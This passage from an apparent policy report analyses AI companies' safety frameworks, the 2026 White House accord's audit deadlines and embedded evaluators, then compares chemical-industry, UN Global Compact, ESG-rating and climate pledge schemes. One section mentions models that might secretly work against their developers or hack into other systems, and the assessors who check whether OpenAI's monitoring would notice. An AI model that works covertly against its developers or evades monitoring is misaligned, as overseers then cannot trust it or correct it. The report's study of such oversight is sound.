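The legal deadlines fell close to the dates of the AI Safety Index, which makes their effects hard to separate.

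| Company document | Latest index edition | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's first finished framework, 20 August 2025 | July 2025 | EU duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| xAI's revised framework, 30 December 2025 | December 2025 | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Meta's second framework, 7 April 2026 | December 2025 | SB 53 had been in force for three months |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | December 2025 | SB 53 had been in force for four months |
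| OpenAI's account of how it follows the EU Code, July 2026 | July 2026 | The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026 |

The companies' own statements suggest that they were responding to the law. xAI stated that its December framework complied with SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune that its new framework explains how its practices fit "specific regulatory requirements", and *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) links the July account to approaching enforcement. None of these documents is known to cite a scorecard as a reason. Companies may prefer citing a legal duty to admitting that a bad grade embarrassed them, but a legal duty with a deadline is also the simpler explanation.

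The five companies with fuller frameworks, according to the 2026 index, were all American. If grades alone had produced the frameworks, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai should have responded too. But the American companies are also richer, and most already had frameworks. Mistral does not fit the legal explanation well, because it signed the whole EU Code and still has not published a framework.

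The first frameworks came before the state laws, so the laws can't explain why they appeared. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and about ten of the Seoul signatories had frameworks by early 2025, months before California passed SB 53. The voluntary frameworks may also have made the law easier to pass, since legislators could require companies to follow a document that many had already written. If so, this effect of the pledges wouldn't show up in a comparison of signatories with outsiders, because the law now applies to both.

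### Whether liability makes companies promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Suppose one company promises outside testing before every release, another promises it "where appropriate", and each skips it for two releases. The first could owe up to $2 million and the second perhaps nothing for the same conduct.

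Around the time California's SB 53 became law, companies weakened their promises to pause, but liability was probably not the main reason. OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors in April 2025, before the bill passed. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for its February 2026 change, and it had already published a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

OpenAI's legal framework also adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its voluntary one. The legal framework's four categories match four of the dangers that the Commission says providers of the most advanced models must address. A law that names the risks can therefore keep companies from leaving them out, while California's approach relies more on what each company is willing to write. The AI Office can also judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so vague wording should protect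 a company less in Europe.

Meta's record is the best evidence that legal force discourages companies from signing. Meta joined the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, none of which carries a penalty, but refused to sign the EU Code, which helps a regulator judge whether a company obeys the law. Yet in April 2026, with SB 53 in force, Meta published a more detailed framework than before.

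Having separate documents for regulators and the public might let a company keep making ambitious promises without legal risk. OpenAI now has both kinds, and calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. But Bonta's complaint relies on OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies, so a company can't assume a court will look only at the document it wrote for the regulator.

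## The 2026 White House accord: dated promises without penalties

Six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, making further public assurances about AI safety but accepting no new regulator. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump also signed. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Trump posted the accord as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

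### What the companies signed

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
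- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that they would take these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

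AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that skips a step. Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the force's job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Neither task amounts to inspecting companies, but one of the force's four leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue firms for misleading consumers about promises like these.

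Critics focused on the lack of penalties. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more favourable, saying the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

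### The dates set in December

CNA (2026) reports that officials met the six signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes more of the White House statement, including the promise of "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls.

| Milestone | Deadline | Public evidence that would settle it | Room for argument |
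|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Who leads it, what it checks and whom it reports to | A company could rename a team it already has |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, and the scope and length of the contract | The accord also accepts an "evaluator", so a narrow test of one model might count |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The roadmap itself, with dates | The controls themselves have no deadline |
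| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | The text of the standards | Nobody has said how high the minimum is, or whether companies must publish it |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The members' names, the date and a summary of what they concluded | Companies only "will aim" to do this |

The roadmap is the easiest item to check, because the companies agreed to announce it. They also agreed to hire an auditor, but the published wording does not require them to name it. The board meeting is the weakest promise, because a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had aimed for January.

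The deadlines also come in an odd order, since companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and the technical controls could come much later. A company could therefore meet every deadline and have no new control in operation in February 2027. However, finding an auditor takes time, and a good one might help a company see what its standards lack.

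Anthropic announced an outside evaluator 11 days before it signed the accord, and OpenAI announced four 17 days before the December meeting. Announcements from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would therefore be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

### More precise than 2023 on dates, less on substance

The 2023 White House commitments had no deadlines, and researchers needed 30 questions to make them scorable. Scoring all six companies on the 2026 accord's five milestones would take 30 judgements in total, and a single announcement would settle many of them.

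But the 2023 text was more specific about what companies should do. It covered radiological dangers, models that copy themselves, the protection of model weights and public reporting on what models can and can't do. The accord's four layers cover fewer dangers and don't require companies to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so outsiders may never learn what it finds.

Both pledges are vague about outside auditing. O'Brien and Miller reported in July 2023 that some of the earlier commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold companies to account. Three years later, the companies have promised to have an auditor by a set date but still haven't said what kind of auditor it will be.

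Dates may also help because the accord's first deadlines fall within months of the signing, while the administration that asked for the promises is still in office to ask about them. In November 2024, after Trump's election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments whether they would stick to them. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

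### Who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity and AI auditing firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the main risks out of its report. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from such rules, but her reading of the accord is accurate.

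For now, each company picks its own auditor and negotiates the terms. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The day Anthropic announced the choice, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

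Anthropic's direct payment does not by itself fail this test, because the letter objects only to payment tied to results. Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic is a bigger problem. NPR reports that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict.

METR, the nonprofit that keeps the list of safety frameworks, takes no payment from AI companies. It was in talks with Anthropic about taking part in the evaluation at its own expense. But critics including David Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR discloses that free use of companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

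Evaluators also depend on companies for time and access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help people misuse biology, five business days to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

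An evaluator's access probably matters more than who pays for the evaluation. An evaluator that is paid by a company but can see the company's training records and publish its findings would tell the public more than an unpaid one given four days with a finished model. State law may supply some of the missing rules. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois now requires safety audits and that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors.

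### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei had made a stronger promise than the accord's. In an essay arguing that companies should slow the pace of development, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*), and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company that day.

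Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on 18 September. Accenture's evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that many details were undecided.

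OpenAI took two months. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test its monitoring systems as well.
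- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also publish some findings.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards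 exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The publication rules are more generous, according to Apollo's account of them, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can therefore keep some facts out of the report, but readers should be able to tell that something is missing.

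Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's promise under the accord but not Altman's September pledge. That seems right, since the accord asks only for independent assessments. OpenAI cited the accord when announcing the programme but, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention the pledge. Anthropic has not yet shown that it has kept the stronger promise either. It does not appear to have published rules for Accenture as detailed as those for Apollo, so critics have had less to object to.

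### Rivals or incidents?

Altman's quick reply looks like a result of peer pressure. OpenAI adopted a rival's specific promise within a day, in almost the same terms. Embedded evaluation was new to the industry, so the similar wording is hard to explain any other way. But peer pressure seems to have done more to produce the pledge than to make OpenAI carry it out in full.

The summer's incidents probably explain why both companies were willing to make any promises at all. Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. The accord has a clause on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects the clause to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

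But incidents alone did not lead companies to promise embedded evaluators. Common Dreams lists Google and Meta among the companies that disclosed incidents after July, and neither appears to have made that promise. The two companies that made it had both already had serious break-ins and publicly supported slowing down. With only two such companies, we can't say which factor mattered more.

Legal pressure is a third possibility. California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. OpenAI must have negotiated with the four organisations before then, so the suit can't have prompted the programme, but the state's investigation, which began in August, might have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence quoted, OpenAI says only that the assessments "support our commitments"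 under the accord.

Other executives expressed approval but made no matching promise. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but xAI does not appear to have announced evaluators. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Huang said that a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it. He could sign the accord without changing his mind because its text makes every company responsible for its own technology. The accord extended a weaker form of Amodei's idea to four more companies, in which an outside auditor does not get an employee's access.

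### Developers outside the accord

Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the gathering that produced the accord, according to Common Dreams, but none of the three companies signed it. Amazon and Microsoft both joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, so they do not oppose such pledges in general. No account of the meeting explains whether they declined or were not asked. Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers have not signed either.

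No one seems to be trying to bring other companies in, either. The White House listed only the six signatories as attending the December meeting, and it set no date for adding others. Crowell & Moring notes that the text is presented as a statement on behalf of companies "training and deploying frontier models", a much larger group than the six, and that it is not yet clear whether companies that only deploy models will adopt it.

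Joining later could also mean accepting standards that larger rivals wrote. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive audit process. Crowell & Moring says the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company outside the accord could cite audit costs or antitrust risk as a reason for staying out.

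Congress could bind these companies by law without their signatures. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation.

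## Voluntary schemes and ratings for companies: chemicals, pollution and the UN Global Compact

The AI pledges are at most about three years old, and outsiders have no agreed way to measure how much danger a developer's conduct creates. Older voluntary schemes for companies are easier to judge. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected figures on how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals larger manufacturing plants release, and plants must report even if their owners have made no pledge. Researchers have used this register to test whether companies polluted less after joining a pledge or after being rated.

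### Responsible Care before outside audits

The US chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the code, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Each company judged its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

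Members promised to follow procedures but did not commit to any particular level of emissions. One practice in the code called for ongoing reductions in waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but it expelled none in the first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and recorded how far each plant was above or below that level.

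Firms that polluted more than others of the same size and type were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large, well-known firms and those that mainly made chemicals. Heavy polluters may have wanted the protection of a respectable label, though they also had the most to learn from other members. An AI pledge may instead attract careful companies and look effective for that reason.

Comparing pollution levels would therefore have made the code look worse than it was, so King and Lenox compared how fast emissions fell. The table uses their estimates to show how much the yearly rate of improvement changed after 1990, in percentage points.

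| Comparison | Non-members | Members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 | −9.1 |
| Companies, each compared with its own past | +11.9 | +1.1 | −10.8 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 | −7.4 |
| Plants, each compared with its own past | +19.3 | +10.7 | −8.6 |

Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' did in every comparison. On a second measure, which judged companies against others in the same branch of the industry, members also improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. But when the researchers compared each company with its own past, that gap could have been due to chance. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. There is therefore better evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed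 it down.

Non-members improved faster than members, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped to turn public attention towards companies that had not adopted it. If so, the code improved non-members' conduct more than members'. But the study cannot separate this effect from other changes around 1990. The government's emissions register was also new at the time and could have embarrassed non-members even without the code.

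Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the study period, so the trade association could truthfully have reported large cuts by its members even if the code had contributed nothing.

### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox thought the code needed penalties from "informed outsiders", people who could investigate a company and had no stake in protecting it. When the Duke Chronicle covered their work in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. An unfavourable public evaluation may therefore have helped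 to change the scheme's rules, even though it named no individual company as a failure.

From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no detectable average effect on emissions under several different statistical assumptions.

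*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 plants and also found no statistically significant effect, in this case on accidents. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors and cover the same industry over the same years. Neither proves that certification did nothing, because an effect could have been too small to detect or limited to certain plants.

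This is probably due in large part to what the auditors checked. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the certificate set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Audits under the 2026 White House accord could have the same weakness if they only confirm that internal controls exist.

In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports that nearly 1,200 plants run by its members undergo outside audits. Since 2017 members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, though 14% more plants reported them. Without the same figures for non-members, neither change shows what Responsible Care achieved.

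### The UN Global Compact's reports and expulsions

The UN Global Compact, founded in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Unlike the early Responsible Care, it often expels members. Each company must publish an annual report on its progress. Under the early rules that CSRwire describes, the Compact's website listed a company that missed one deadline as "non-communicating" and one that missed two in a row as "inactive". After a year as inactive, a company lost its membership. The Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024) bars former members from using its name or logo.

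The Compact first removed companies in January 2008, when it dropped 394. By early 2012 the total was 3,123, according to TriplePundit's *UN Global Compact Expels Thousands of Companies* (2012). The Compact's own list of *Delisted Participants*, with entries up to September 2024, has 16,107 names, though some are not companies. The Compact removed all of them for failing to report on time.

Expulsions on this scale have not stopped the Compact from growing. In the second half of 2014, it removed 372 companies, about 10% of the participants due to report, while 729 joined, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. The Compact had more than 23,000 member companies in 2025, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, according to its review of the year, *2025*.

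These expulsions enforce reporting, which is only a small part of what companies promise. A company can stay by reporting slow progress each year, but it has to leave if it never files a report, even if it treats its workers well. The rule does remove companies that joined and then forgot about the Compact. But being on the list shows that a company has kept up with its reports, and little about how it behaves.

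Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, compared US companies inside and outside the Compact to see whether members benefit from the UN's reputation without improving their practices. They found that members did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental matters of human rights and the environment, and improved only on more superficial ones. This fits the Compact's incentives, since a company can write a new policy for its annual report at little expense, while cleaner factories cost much more and are not required for membership.

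Some of the difference between members and non-members may be a selection effect. *The United Nations global compact*, an earlier article by the same researchers, concluded more cautiously that the Compact had not yet shown it could produce general improvements beyond what members would have made anyway. Both articles are more than ten years old, and the Compact has since changed its reporting rules and roughly doubled in size.

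### What companies did after a poor rating

A company can decide whether to join a pledge, but it usually can't decide whether an outsider rates it. KLD Research and Analytics rated American companies on their environmental and social record for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. It expanded its ratings to the 1,000 largest public companies in 2001 and to the next 2,000 in 2003. Because KLD selected these companies by size, researchers could study the ratings without worrying that cleaner companies had volunteered.

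*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used the expansion as a natural experiment. Its working-paper version, *Shamed and Able*, reports a sample of more than 650 companies. Companies that received a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies that KLD rated better or did not rate. The biggest improvements came from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply.

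This is better evidence of an effect than a comparison of members and non-members, but poorly rated companies might have improved anyway. King and Lenox found that unusually dirty chemical companies tended to improve faster the following year, partly because a single accident can make one year look bad. Companies with good ratings may also have had fewer easy ways left to cut pollution.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied the same ratings and found a slightly different pattern. Both poorly rated and better-rated companies cut emissions more than unrated companies did, and the two rated groups did not clearly differ. Their sample was smaller (252 companies), and most of the better-rated group had neutral rather than good ratings. Still, the result suggests that companies may respond to being watched as well as to being criticised.

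A good rating may have drawbacks. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research which found that companies respond to favourable ratings, but probably not in the way the raters intended. The article cites a 2014 dissertation by B. W. Lewis on how positive recognition leads companies to give less to charity. A company at the top of an AI safety index might likewise decide that it has done enough.

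### Whether ratings change companies that nobody rates

Sharkey and Bromley mainly asked whether ratings also affect companies that have none. They followed their 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, which gave them 854 yearly observations. For each company, they calculated the share of its peers that KLD had rated. They identified peers by comparing the words public companies use to describe their products in annual filings. On average, KLD rated 26% of a company's peers, and this share rose sharply as KLD expanded.

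The researchers then tested whether a company's emissions fell as KLD rated more of its peers. They compared each company with its own past, which removes constant differences between companies, such as location or culture. They also accounted for the company's size, the number of its plants, how many of its peers were large, and whether those peers were cutting emissions at the time.

An unrated company might respond because its managers expect to be rated soon and want to improve first. They may also learn from better-rated rivals, or meet them in trade associations where expectations are changing. Sharkey and Bromley compare this with Shimshack and Ward's earlier research on water pollution, which found that fining a few firms reduced pollution across the state because other firms took the regulator more seriously.

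On average, rating companies had an effect close to zero on their unrated peers, and it could easily be due to chance. The researchers found one exception when they divided industries by how strictly the government regulates them and how much competition they face.

| As KLD rated more of a company's peers | Less regulated | More regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
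| Companies without a rating | No clear change | Emissions fell | No clear change | No clear change |
| Companies with a poor rating | No clear change | Emissions fell | No clear change | Emissions fell |
| Companies with a better or neutral rating | Emissions fell | Emissions fell | Emissions fell | Emissions fell |

The more regulated industries were mining, oil exploration, paper, chemicals, petroleum refining, metals and utilities. Unrated companies in these industries polluted less as KLD rated more of their peers. Competition made no such difference to unrated companies, although it did to companies with poor ratings. Customers who can switch suppliers may punish a company for a bad rating, but an unrated company has none. A regulator can inspect any company in the industry, rated or not.

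For an unrated company in a regulated industry, each extra percentage point of rated peers went with a fall in emissions of about 7%:

1 − e^(0.004 − 0.080) ≈ 0.07

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that ten extra points would cut emissions by more than half, which seems far too much for a rating of another company. The method may be responsible, because the researchers used the logarithm of emissions after adding one pound to include companies that reported zero. On that scale, a company that goes from 7,000 pounds to zero counts about 13 times as much as one that cuts its emissions in half. A few companies that stopped releasing listed chemicals could therefore account for much of the estimate.

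The exception could also be a coincidence. If ratings of peers had no effect, a result this strong would still appear about 2% of the time in a single test. Sharkey and Bromley tested unrated companies in four settings and had not predicted where an effect would appear. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one such result rises to about 8%:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.08

The real tests overlap because they divide the same companies in two different ways, so 8% is only a rough guide. The result is suggestive but needs to be confirmed in another sample.

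Another difficulty is that KLD expanded its coverage in 2001 and 2003, so the share of rated peers jumped for many companies at once. Sharkey and Bromley could allow for a steady decline in pollution over time, but not for events in those years. If new rules or high energy prices hit the regulated industries in 2003, some of the resulting change in pollution could look like a response to ratings. They acknowledge that they did not assign ratings or peers at random and recommend looking for a natural experiment.

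They also checked whether companies had reported lower emissions without actually cutting them. If so, the fall should have been smaller in states where inspectors visit more often, because lying there is riskier. The fall was no smaller in those states. But the inspection figures came from 2009, several years after the study period, and each company was assigned to the state where it had its headquarters, which may not be where its plants are.

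Four years may also be too short to show the ratings' long-term effects. Unrated companies in other industries might have followed their peers later, and the response in the regulated industries might have faded as managers got used to the ratings.

### Why joining did less than being rated

Companies got most of the reward from Responsible Care and the Global Compact as soon as they joined, because they could then use the scheme's name. They could keep using it by assessing themselves or filing a report. Both schemes let companies decide how much to improve, so a company could free ride on the efforts of cleaner members.

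Unlike the voluntary schemes, KLD rated companies even if they ignored it, and they could not improve their ratings by signing anything. Investors used the ratings to decide which shares to buy, so a poor rating could cost a company money. Many fixes were also quick and cheap. Companies cut emissions by checking for leaks every few hours, fitting drip cups or replacing chemical baths less often, and some of these measures saved money.

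These four bodies of evidence do not show that ratings always do more than pledges. The studies cover different companies and years, and nobody randomly assigned companies to a pledge or a rating. Companies with poor ratings reacted to the rating of their peers only where they faced strict regulation or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings should add to regulation and competition, not replace them.

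Nuclear power shows that a voluntary scheme can work better when a regulator backs it. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent money on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a less careful rival.

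AI also has few leading developers, but they compete intensely, and the dangers that matter most have no measure comparable to pounds of arsenic. The small number of companies also limits what researchers can learn. Sharkey and Bromley needed 252 companies to find one uncertain effect on unrated firms, while the AI Safety Index grades nine.

Unlike the unrated companies in the pollution studies, some companies outside the AI pledges are already graded. The Future of Life Institute grades Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Chatterji and Toffel's results are more relevant to these companies, and suggest that a poor grade is most likely to lead to improvement where improving is cheap. Sharkey and Bromley's results apply better to smaller developers that no index covers. These developers seem most likely to respond to their rivals' grades in places like the EU, where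 a regulator can already demand their documents. However, the studies measured whether companies polluted less, not whether they joined a scheme, so a developer might improve its safety tests after seeing its rivals' grades and still never sign a pledge.

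## International schemes for governments: climate pledges, rankings and blacklists

Governments that promise restraint are tempted to free ride, just as companies are, and no world authority can make them keep their word. International schemes therefore rely heavily on publicity. Some review only the countries that have joined, while others grade countries whether or not they have agreed to be graded, which makes it possible to see how outsiders respond.

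### Paris pledges and a laboratory test of review

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, just as an AI company decides how much to promise in its safety framework. Countries report on their progress, experts review the reports, and other governments discuss them. All the countries also periodically assess whether their combined efforts are enough. A country that misses its target faces no penalty.

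Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, point out that emissions figures alone can't show whether pledge and review works. The first pledges ran until 2025 or 2030, and even when all the results are in, nobody will know what countries would have emitted without the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore designed a game that could be played with or without the review.

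They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Each chip given, black or red, paid every player in the group 5 cents. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The black chips stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions and the red ones for expensive ways, though the instructions never mentioned the climate.

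Suppose a group has already given 60 chips and one player considers adding a red one. The chip would reduce the chance of the €20 loss by two percentage points, worth 40 cents to each player, and pay each of them another 5 cents. The five players together would gain €2.25 from a chip that costs €1, but the player who gave it would get back only 45 cents. If everyone gave everything, each player would finish with €24, compared with €14.50 if nobody gave anything.

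Before giving, each player proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount and gave chips in two rounds. Everyone could see all the figures, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Barrett (2015), in slides for a symposium, called such a review "cheap talk" that in theory should change nothing, although people in earlier experiments had responded to disapproval.

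| When players graded one another | Average proposed target, in chips | Chips given, lowest and highest group | Average grade from others | Average grade for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | 35 to 78 | – | – |
| After the pledges | 92 | 54 to 85 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Between the two rounds of giving | 85 | 30 to 92 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| After the second round | 92 | 25 to 95 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Review had a clearer effect on players' proposed targets and pledges than on their contributions. The rise in proposed targets from 79 to 92 chips is unlikely to be due to chance, and pledges rose with the targets. But in every version of the game, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds made no detectable difference to contributions.

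Grading at the end may have increased contributions. Groups in that version gave 19% more than groups without a review, which reduced the average chance of the loss from 84% to 62%, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect or show one by chance. If the effect is real, players must have given more because they expected to be graded, since the grades came after their last decision. A scorecard with a publication date announced in advance could work the same way.

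Players graded broken promises harshly. In the final review, a player who pledged 20 chips and gave 10 could expect a grade about 1.6 points worse than one who pledged 10 and gave 10. This is the same pattern as activists' anger at BP, and it gives a cautious player a reason to pledge little. Players also graded themselves more leniently than others graded them, by more than a point in the later reviews. This is a reason to distrust schemes whose members assess themselves.

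Free riders seem to have done a lot of damage. Barrett and Dannenberg counted the players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The 11 most successful groups had one such player in total, while the six groups that failed completely had ten. The other players gave less once they saw someone holding back. The comparison exaggerates the damage a little, because a free rider's missing chips also made the group more likely to fail. But the players' reaction resembles that of an AI company that keeps its promises only while its rivals keep theirs.

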